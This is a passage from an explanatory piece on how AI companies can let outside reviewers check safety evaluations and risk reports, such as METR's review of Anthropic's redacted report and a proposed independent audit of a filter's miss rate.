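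Several arrangements fall between full publication and secrecy. The bug bounty lets researchers report weaknesses privately. NNSA and Anthropic used synthetic prompts to test the nuclear classifier without exposing classified information or users' conversations. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

A company can also publish a redacted report and show the full text to selected reviewers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would do this with its report on sabotage risks and ask the reviewers whether each redaction was appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how such a review can work. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.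 In its review, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see.

These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the trust had not done so as of August.

METR's review covered automated research, and a similar review of a filter would need access to traffic as well as text. The reviewer could choose a random sample of stored requests, label them on the company's computers and publish only the counts, the uncertainty intervals and the share of traffic that the sample represents. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures, and the public would have a miss rate calculated by someone outside the company.
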